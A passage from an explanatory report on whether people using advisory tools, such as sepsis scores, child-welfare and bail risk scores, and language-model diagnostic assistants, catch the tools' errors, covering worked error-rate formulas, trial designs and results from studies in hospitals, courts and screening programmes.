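These users make more errors with the tool than without it once its error rate, e, passes about 22%. When e is below about 5%, the users introduce more errors than they correct. If the tool is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, they correct 4 of those errors but spoil about 20 of the 990 right answers. An organisation might still want a person in charge of such a tool, perhaps because the law requires it, but it couldn't claim that the person reduces the number of errors.

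When a tool changes, its users may change how often they follow its wrong advice and how often they reject its correct advice. Suppose developers halve the tool's error rate from 10% to 5%, and its users, who now see fewer mistakes, start following 60% of its wrong advice instead of 15%. If they still reject 2% of its correct advice, wrong decisions rise from 33 to 49 per 1,000 cases.

The rates at which users accept and reject advice in one experiment don't transfer safely to another tool. The clinicians in Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses's study accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the right ones. With a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, those rates would give 198 errors per 1,000 recommendations, about twice as many as the tool makes alone. But more than half of the recommendations in the study were wrong, and the clinicians learned this as they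 went along, so they had good reason to reject more advice than they would from a better tool.

Many studies don't report enough to work out a and o. Of the 45 clinical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only 13 separated the results for right and wrong advice. Without that separation, very different behaviour can produce the same overall figure. With e at 10%, a final error rate of 8% could come from users who follow 62% of wrong advice and reject 2% of right advice, or from users who follow 8% and reject 8%. The first group needs to question the tool more, and the second mostly needs to trust it more.

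The formula also counts every error equally, so a hospital that thinks a missed case of sepsis is much worse than a needless course of antibiotics should apply the formula separately to misses and false alarms. And it counts every rejection of wrong advice as a corrected error, but when there are more than two possible answers, a doctor who rejects the software's wrong diagnosis may settle on another wrong one.

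### Cases that are hard for both

If the tool and the user tend to get the same cases wrong, as could happen on the hypothetical ward, multiplying their error rates underestimates how often both are wrong.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cases are easy, and the tool and the user each get 2% of them wrong. The other 200 are hard, and each gets 40% of them wrong. Each then makes 16 + 80 = 96 errors, a rate of 9.6%. Multiplying 9.6% by itself predicts about 9 cases in which both are wrong. But even if their errors are independent within the easy cases and within the hard ones, the expected number is

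800 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32 + 32 ≈ 32.

The covariance term in Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi's formula accounts for the difference. Littlewood and others developed this approach in reliability engineering for safety systems that run two differently built programs side by side, and Strigini and his colleagues applied it to people working with software.

The example also shows why a user's general competence is a poor guide to a. This user is wrong in fewer than a tenth of all cases, but she would independently make the same mistake in about a third of the cases that the tool gets wrong (32 of 96), because most of those cases are hard. A hospital that estimated a from its doctors' overall error rate would expect them to catch about 87 of the tool's 96 errors, but without further help they would catch at most about 64. Warning doctors about automation bias wouldn't close this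 gap, since the user in the example never looked at the advice.

There is some evidence of this overlap between users' and tools' errors. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists' answers before seeing the AI's opinion were wrong 49% of the time on pictures the AI got wrong, and 33% of the time on pictures it got right. If the errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 402 of the 5,352 decisions, but both were wrong in 546. The dermatologists ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 625 decisions, and in 543 of these they had started with it. The AI was wrong on only five pictures, so the overlap could be quite different on another set.

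People do miss the same cases as one another. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, cite a collection of 563 emergency X-rays. Pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can kill if it builds up. Nearly half of the cases that radiologists identified were missed by all of the junior doctors from other specialities who read the same X-rays. If their misses had been independent, they would all have missed the same case much less often.

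Software can help doctors a great deal if it tends to make mistakes on different cases than they do. In Cırıl and colleagues' experiment, 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments judged 20 X-rays, then saw the same X-rays with software markings. On the X-rays with a subtle pneumothorax, the doctors had answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After seeing the marking, they said they would order a CT scan in 211 of those cases (62%). In the other 128 they did not, although the software had drawn a box around the right place.

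The experiment can't be used to estimate a, because the researchers excluded every X-ray that the software had misread. This also removed any cases that were hard for both the software and the doctors. The exact percentages are uncertain because about 30% of the paired answers were logically inconsistent. For example, a doctor reported a pneumothorax and then said the AI had persuaded her not to order a scan.

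### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

Some of the best evidence that users can catch a tool's errors in real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that used government records to score each call from 1 to 20. The score reflected the risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home or that someone would call about the child again. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or more, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

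The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros, so the software had calculated some scores from wrong inputs. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but a few were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared each displayed score with the score the model gave when rerun on corrected inputs.

Workers seemed to notice when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. When a call's corrected score would have triggered the mandatory label, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low. They were also paying some attention to the software, because the share of these highest-risk calls they investigated rose from 58%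 before its introduction to 71% afterwards.

The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that wrongly carried the mandatory label, compared with 66% of all calls that carried it. As a value of a, 57% is close to the pessimistic figure in the worked example. But the workers investigated about 45% of calls overall, so they would probably have investigated many of the wrongly labelled ones anyway. Users can be much better at catching errors in one direction than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of clerical errors in sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges discounted mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

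The workers' success with low scores may look greater than it was. An investigation can turn up new facts about the adults in a household, which could raise the score when the model is rerun. Investigated calls would then be more likely to appear to have been scored too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

The paper suggests two main reasons why the workers did well. They could still open the original records, which showed the family's true history even when the software had read it as zero. They had also learned to assess calls before the software existed. It isn't clear whether staff hired later, who had never worked without a score, would do as well.

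The kind of error affects how many errors users catch. A database fault affects easy and hard cases alike, and the workers could get the correct information from a separate source. The doctor on the hypothetical ward can't find the correct breathing rate in the record, because the copied rate appears there too, so she would have to count the breaths herself. The hotline study also measured errors against the model's own corrected score, so it doesn't show how many of the model's ordinary mistakes, made on correct inputs, the workers caught.

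### Judges and bail scores

The evidence from American bail courts is less encouraging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations.

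It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more defendants than others. The researchers could therefore use the outcomes of the lenient judges' cases to help estimate how people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone didn't count against a judge. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with those from releasing the 80% the algorithm rated safest.

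On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) by 2.4 percentage points, which is 15% of the average rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, because overriding its correct recommendations did more harm than overriding its wrong ones prevented. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done no worse by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

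The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They had about the same experience and politics as the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the algorithm's own inputs in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

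These judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Their results may therefore be a poor guide to professions in which people examine the patient or interview the claimant before deciding.

Public pressure doesn't seem to make overrides more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. Overrides can also affect groups unequally. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some decision-makers followed the recommendations more than others.

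#### The randomised trial

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether showing a judge the Public Safety Assessment score improves decisions. The score is based on age and criminal history and comes with a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant without a deposit. The researchers randomly chose which cases the judge would see it in. Imai and colleagues believed this was the first real-world randomised trial of such scores in criminal justice (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

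*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 cases and found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Random assignment makes such a change measurable even though some outcomes are missing, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well if released without bail. If the judge correctly releases fewer of these people in one group, she must be demanding bail unnecessarily from correspondingly more of them.

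The score may have made little difference to errors because it made little difference to decisions. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when she hadn't seen it and 75.5% when she had, so seeing it raised agreement by only about 6 cases in 100. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scores in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that judges who had the score followed it 70% of the time, but in the trial's own table that is roughly the rate of agreement when the judge hadn't seen the score.

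In Dane County, following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, so her discretion protected defendants from a harsh tool. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges' discretion made decisions worse. The studies' different methods may explain part of this difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed the Dane County tool's recommendations as they stood, so their severity counted against the tool. It recommended cash bail in 36.5% of the cases that the judge decided without seeing its recommendation, and she imposed cash bail in 25.2% of them. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, which tests only how well the algorithm ranks defendants. A tool that ranks defendants well but has a badly set threshold could therefore do well by Angelova and colleagues' method and poorly by Ben-Michael and colleagues'.

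The verdict on the Dane County tool also depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. For violent crime, the judge alone did better than the tool alone if an unnecessary demand for bail counted at least about a third as much as a missed offence. For missed court dates, an unnecessary demand had to count at least about 1.6 times as much.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges show little sign of over-relying on them. In Virginia, one sentencing tool's influence declined over time. These findings should reassure people who fear that judges will obey the software. But they don't establish that judges catch its errors, because a judge who ignores all advice also avoids being misled, while gaining nothing from the advice that is right.

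### What the pooled experiments found

Results from one court or hospital may reflect the particular tool used there, so it helps to compare many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in units of standard deviation to pool tasks with different scoring systems. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems it examined, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI, as with an advisory tool.

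On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person and the AI performed better alone. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

One set of experiments, which used the same design for several tasks, makes the contrast concrete.

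| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |

People who departed from the AI's advice on the hotel reviews lost four more right answers in every 100 than they gained, but on the birds they gained 17 more than they lost. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This fits the figures, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

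To test the argument that users' discretion catches a tool's errors, researchers have to compare users who have the tool with the tool alone. When the tool was better than its users, the two together were on average less accurate than the tool alone, and organisations often buy a tool because it is better than its users. The comparison with unaided staff matters more when deciding whether to give staff the tool, since a hospital often can't legally let the AI decide alone, and the results of that comparison are good.

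The pattern seems to hold for generative AI too. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison, because most experimenters hadn't measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The results closely match those of the 2024 analysis, which people did by hand, so a gross error is less likely.

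Both analyses found very large differences between experiments, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular tool. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over unaided people in the 2026 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task than when both attempted the whole. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory, because experiments that divided up the work may have differed in other ways.

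### When discretion helps

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a person's ability to catch an AI's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether she can identify them, and whether she can act on them effectively. We can be more specific about the first two using the field studies.

Users detect errors most easily when they have a separate source of information about whatever the tool got wrong, as the hotline workers had in the original records. Users who see only the tool's inputs, or a summary the tool has written, have much less information to check against. The separate source helps only if users have time to consult it and do so in their ordinary work.

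Extra information helps only if the user knows how much weight to give it. Most of the bail judges had facts that the algorithm lacked, but using them made their decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the most relevant factors outside the algorithm. An organisation could go further and ask users to override the tool only on stated grounds, such as a visible error in the inputs or a fact on an agreed list. None of these studies tested such a rule, and it could stop the best judges from using insights that nobody had listed.

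The user's skill relative to the tool's also matters, particularly on the cases where they disagree. A doctor who is less accurate than the software overall may still be right in most of their disagreements if she objects only when she has strong evidence. Her discretion is then valuable, but the hospital can't tell this from her average accuracy and has to follow up the disagreements.

On the hypothetical ward, the doctor's chance of catching an error depends on the kind of error. If she examines each patient, she has a good chance of catching a score that rests on a copied breathing rate, because she can count the breaths and easily interpret the result. She is much less likely to catch the error when a patient's sepsis develops without obvious signs and his observations are all correct, since he may look well to her for the same reasons that he scores low. A hospital that relies on her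 discretion would need to know what share of the score's errors are of each kind, which it couldn't learn from how often she overrides the score.

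## Testing the tool and its user together before release

To find out whether the deterioration score helps its doctors, the hypothetical hospital has to compare doctors who have the score with doctors who don't. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* puts the question as whether physicians supported by AI outperform physicians working alone, and under what conditions. The quantity to estimate is

effect of the tool = average result with the tool − average result without it,

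for stated users, cases and working conditions. The result can be a decision, such as whether the doctor orders antibiotics, or an outcome, such as whether the patient ends up in intensive care.

The hospital might choose to measure the share of septic patients who receive antibiotics within an hour of their first abnormal sign, when junior doctors look after thirty patients each at night. The result could be quite different for consultants with ten patients each. The trial also needs to define "without the tool". A doctor without a language model can normally still search the web or open a reference work, so a trial that also removes those makes the model look more useful than it is.

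Testing the tool alone can't replace this comparison. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average, apparently because they gave it too little weight. The average also hid differences between radiologists, since assistance can help some and harm others.

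### Old records and silent running

Developers usually begin with retrospective testing, in which they run the tool on old records and compare its output with what is known about the patients. This is inexpensive and can cover thousands of cases, enough to reveal that a tool works badly for a particular group. It cannot show how the tool influences doctors, because the doctors in those records never saw its output. Old records can also be more complete than live ones, since they may include information that arrived after the doctor made a decision, such as a later blood result.

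In silent running, the tool processes live patients' data and records its output without showing it to anyone. This tests the real data feed. If the hospital asked an auditor to count some patients' breaths, it could find out how often nurses copy the previous breathing rate instead of counting. Clinicians also make unaided decisions on the same cases that the tool scores, so the hospital can measure how often the clinicians and the tool miss the same patient.

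Suppose that 100 patients deteriorate during three months of silent running. The doctors treat 30 of them late, and the score would have flagged 18 of those 30 in time. Alerts could have prevented late treatment for at most 18 patients. The hospital still wouldn't know how many of those 18 alerts its doctors would have acted on, or how many of the 70 patients treated on time they would have treated late because no alert appeared.

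A Swedish mammography study called ScreenTrustCAD used a similar arrangement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and that examinations with a high AI score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them. The researchers could therefore work out what would have happened with other combinations of readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.09). That result supports using the AI as an independent reader, but it isn't evidence of how a radiologist reads after seeing the AI's marks.

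### Reader studies

In a reader study, several users, called readers, judge the same cases with and without the tool. Having many readers and cases lets researchers separate the tool's effect from the skill of one reader or the difficulty of one case. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, gives an example in which software raised readers' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly clear) from 77% to 79%, with about the same reading time.

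Reader studies measure influence directly, but under artificial conditions. Participants know that no patient depends on their answers, and nobody interrupts them. *ESR Essentials* reports that AI clearly outperformed radiologists in reader studies but roughly matched them when researchers compared it with the original readings of consecutive screening patients. The sets of cases differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable. One possible explanation is that radiologists perform worse in a study than at work, where they may have earlier images and a colleague to ask. If so, a reader study would overstate how much help they need.

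Many studies also include few clinicians. Jackson and colleagues excluded 222 papers from their review at the last stage of screening because fewer than 30 clinicians had taken part. Having five radiologists read a thousand cases can provide precise information about those five, but very little about how other radiologists would perform.

### Crossover designs and carry-over

Researchers often have each reader work both with and without the tool, which is called a crossover design. Each reader serves as her own comparison, so differences in skill between readers largely cancel out. But something from the first period can affect the second, which is called carry-over. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases alone and then, on the same day, did so again with a language model's suggestions. They couldn't look anything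 up between the rounds, but any improvement could still come partly from thinking about each case twice.

Randomising the order partly solves this problem. Suppose readers are right 70% of the time without a tool and 80% with it, and what they learn from using it raises their later unaided accuracy by 6 percentage points.

| Order | Without the tool | With the tool | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
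| Without, then with | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| With, then without | 76% | 80% | 4 points |

Averaging the two groups gives a benefit of 7 points, although the tool's effect on a reader who has never used it is 10 points. If using the tool instead made readers careless and their later unaided work 6 points worse, the average would be 13.

A break of several weeks lets readers forget the cases, and using different cases in each period removes the memory problem. But neither undoes what readers have learned about reading scans or a new habit of waiting for the tool's marks. The safest analysis uses only the first period, in which half the readers have the tool and half don't, though this gives up the main advantage of a crossover, which is comparing each reader's performance with and without the tool.

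### Measuring appropriate reliance

If users record an answer before they see the advice, researchers can measure how well they rely on it. Two shares are needed:

correction rate = wrong first answers that the user corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

retention rate = right first answers that the user kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice.

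Suppose doctors on the ward assess 200 patients, then see the score's advice and assess them again. The advice is right for 160 and wrong for 40.

| First answer | Advice | Patients | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 20 |
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 |

The correction rate is 35 ÷ 50 = 70% and the retention rate is 20 ÷ 25 = 80%. The doctors start with 135 right answers, gain 35, lose 5 and finish with 165.

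The two rates need to be read together, because a doctor who always follows the advice has a correction rate of 100% and a retention rate of 0%, and one who always ignores it has the reverse. Adding the rates and subtracting 100% gives a rough measure of whether users can tell good advice from bad when they disagree with it. The ward doctors score 50%, while someone who changed her mind at random would score about zero. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study had a correction rate of 10.0% and a retention rate of 85.6%, so they score about −4%, slightly worse than chance.

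Published results don't always allow the calculation. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors corrected 85 of the 178 wrong first answers for which GPT-5 gave right advice, a correction rate of 48%, and that only 1 of 69 right answers became wrong after wrong advice. But the 69 appear to be all the right first answers, including those that the advice confirmed, so the retention rate could be lower than 68 out of 69.

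A test may hide the score until the doctor has given her own first answer. The rates it measures may not apply on a ward where the screen shows the score before she reaches the patient, because there she has no first answer to defend.

### Why planted errors can overstate vigilance

A good tool makes few errors, which makes it hard to test how users respond to them. If 1% of a tool's advice is wrong, researchers need about 5,000 decisions to observe 50 responses to wrong advice. If they plant errors in about half the cases, as some of the experiments with deliberately wrong advice did, they need only about 100.

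Planting errors also changes what it is reasonable for the user to do. Imagine that a patient looks sicker than his score suggests. The doctor notices this in 60% of patients whose score is misleading and in 5% of those whose score is sound. In a test where half the scores are misleading, the chance that the score is misleading once she notices is

(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 92%.

On a ward where only 1% are misleading, it is

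(0.6 × 0.01) ÷ (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 11%.

The same doctor, reasoning equally well, might reject the score in the test and accept it on the ward. For sepsis, an 11% chance still justifies a second look, but for many decisions it wouldn't. She may also stop looking for signs of error. With thirty patients a day, she would see a misleading score about once every three days and often wouldn't find out that it had misled her.

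The bias can also run the other way, because someone with no real patient at risk may check less carefully than she does at work. A similar problem arises when researchers include more cases of disease than usual. Half the X-rays in Cırıl and colleagues' simulation showed a pneumothorax, and the researchers warn against reading their results as estimates for a normal emergency department.

A better test would put a few errors into long sessions of ordinary work and vary the error rate between groups of users. If users followed 20% of the wrong advice when one recommendation in 3 was wrong, and 45% when one in 20 was, the hospital would have reason to expect them to follow an even larger share of the wrong advice from a tool that errs in one case in 100.

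### Randomising patients, clinicians or sites

A randomised trial in real care can measure outcomes as well as decisions. The kinds of influence the trial can detect depend on what is randomised.

Randomising patients is the most efficient choice, but the same doctor then treats patients from both groups. She may apply what she learns from the tool to patients whose scores she can't see, which makes the tool look less useful. She may also neglect those patients. If the ward screen displayed scores for 15 of her 30 patients, she would probably start with the names shown in red, and the 15 without scores would wait longer. That delay would appear in the trial results as a benefit of the score.

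Randomising clinicians avoids most of this, though colleagues still talk to each other and share patients. Randomising whole sites also captures changes to staffing and routines, such as a hospital giving each doctor more patients because it has the score. But such a trial may have only a dozen sites, and chance differences between them can affect the results more than the tool does.

### Doctors with language models on written cases

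The best-known trial of doctors using a language model is now dated. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour for up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their normal reference sources, and half also had GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial didn't rule out a useful benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but this was based on only three attempts at the six cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined.

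Several randomised trials of open-ended diagnostic reasoning have followed this one, although Sánchez calls it the only one, and most are more favourable. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a version of GPT-4 that made its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it, which served as the baseline, and 82% afterwards. Their 7-point gain includes whatever they would have gained by reconsidering the case without help. The comparison of 85% with 75% is cleaner because the researchers randomly assigned doctors to the two groups.

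The order made no significant difference to the overall score, but doctors who saw the AI's advice first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model was usually right in this trial, which favours whichever order leads doctors to adopt more of its advice, so the result may not count against asking doctors for an independent view first. In the transcripts, the answers of doctors who went first also appeared to influence the AI's supposedly independent analysis. A model's score when tested alone may therefore not reflect the advice it gives after reading the user's opinion.

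Bentegeac and colleagues tested GPT-5 with 97 doctors, mostly French, on difficult kidney cases. Doctors with the model included the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without it. Part of that gap may be because the comparison group had no other resources to consult.

These three trials also measured the model alone, so we can calculate how much of the gap between doctor and model the assistance closed.

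| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues (AI first) | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The trials used different cases, scoring systems and models, so the figures in the last column aren't comparable across trials. They do show that a model's score on its own is a poor predictor of how much doctors will gain from using it. Everett and colleagues report the score for the model alone in their trial as 87% in their results but 90% in their summary.

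Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan, first released as *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The doctors, who had AI training, scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it.

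Language models have also helped doctors make treatment decisions in written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 92 doctors answered questions about managing five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time might reflect useful thought or the burden of checking the model's answers, and a busy doctor may not have it.

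The way a tool presents its advice can also affect its users' accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, doctors who saw the model's standard output were 5.0 points more accurate than doctors without it, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the format of the advice had a large effect overall. A developer who redesigns the screen therefore can't assume that a trial result still holds, even if the model is unchanged.

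### Language models with real patients

Written cases already contain the relevant facts. In a clinic, someone has to collect them by asking the right questions, and a language model that works from the clinician's notes doesn't have what the clinician failed to record.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards rated both plans without knowing which was which. Because of an error in the records system, physicians in the first weeks always saw the unassisted plan first, so the researchers used only the ratings from the later 491 patients.

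The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly said the feedback was helpful. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the assisted plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests didn't show a clear benefit either. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infection that came back negative.

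The model averaged 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The physician isn't always right, but this is the best direct evidence from real patients that users may fail to filter a language model's advice.

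A larger trial in Kenya measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, to work with or without a language model that reviewed their notes and raised alerts. They randomised by officer because one who switched between conditions could carry lessons from one to the other. They still had to exclude 306 patients who had seen officers from both groups.

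Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so 9,347 patients provide less information than the number suggests. With an average of *m* patients per officer and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective sample size is roughly

number of patients ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ).

There were about 91 patients per officer. If ρ were 0.01, the trial would have been worth about 4,900 independent patients.

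Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 assisted patients and 401 unassisted ones, while another contributed 90 and 585. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no effect or a small harm.

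The model clearly improved the notes. Reviewers were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis, treatment plan and general documentation as good. An earlier study of the same tool by the clinic company Penda Health and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors, as judged by independent physicians. Even a real reduction in errors may hardly change how many treatments fail, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the officer writes. But reviewers who see only the record may also rate a plan highly because it matches the notes, even when the notes are incomplete.

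The effect may also have been small because the officers often did not follow the tool's advice in full. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. The experts considered 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers followed only 20% in full and another 57% in part.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for AI assistance comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, the software sent lower-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

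An interim analysis of about 80,000 women found slightly more cancers with AI, but chance could have explained the difference. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the full trial, the AI group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 5.0, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Sánchez.

Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which women develop or notice between screening rounds or within two years of their last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could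 rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard. The trial therefore shows that AI screening is not much worse on this measure, but not whether it is better.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity can rise without a fall in interval cancers, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000, it would have risen to about 78% even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Detecting cancers that would never have caused harm, known as overdiagnosis, also raises sensitivity. None of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

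MASAI is a model for testing a tool and its users together because it measured real readings, workload and later cancers. But it tested a whole way of organising screening, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from radiologists seeing the software's marks and how much from the software deciding which examinations got two readers. AI-STREAM, a Korean study, is closer to a test of advice alone. In a programme where one radiologist reads each examination, the cancer detection rate was 5.70 per 1,000 with the AI's support and 5.01 without it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, AI-STREAM and ScreenTrustCAD for completeness, but advises against using the combined figure because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

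### The FDA's withdrawn guidance

On 6 January 2026, the FDA loosened its interpretation of the American software exemption and withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) notes that the agency gave no reason for the withdrawal. The guidance had adopted principles from an international forum of regulators. According to Akin Gump, it informed the FDA's approach but didn't change what makers had to submit, so withdrawing it doesn't by itself lower the evidence required for a regulated device. But developers and hospitals now have one fewer official reference for what a good clinical evaluation should contain.

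## Judging a tool after release, when its advice has changed the data and the users

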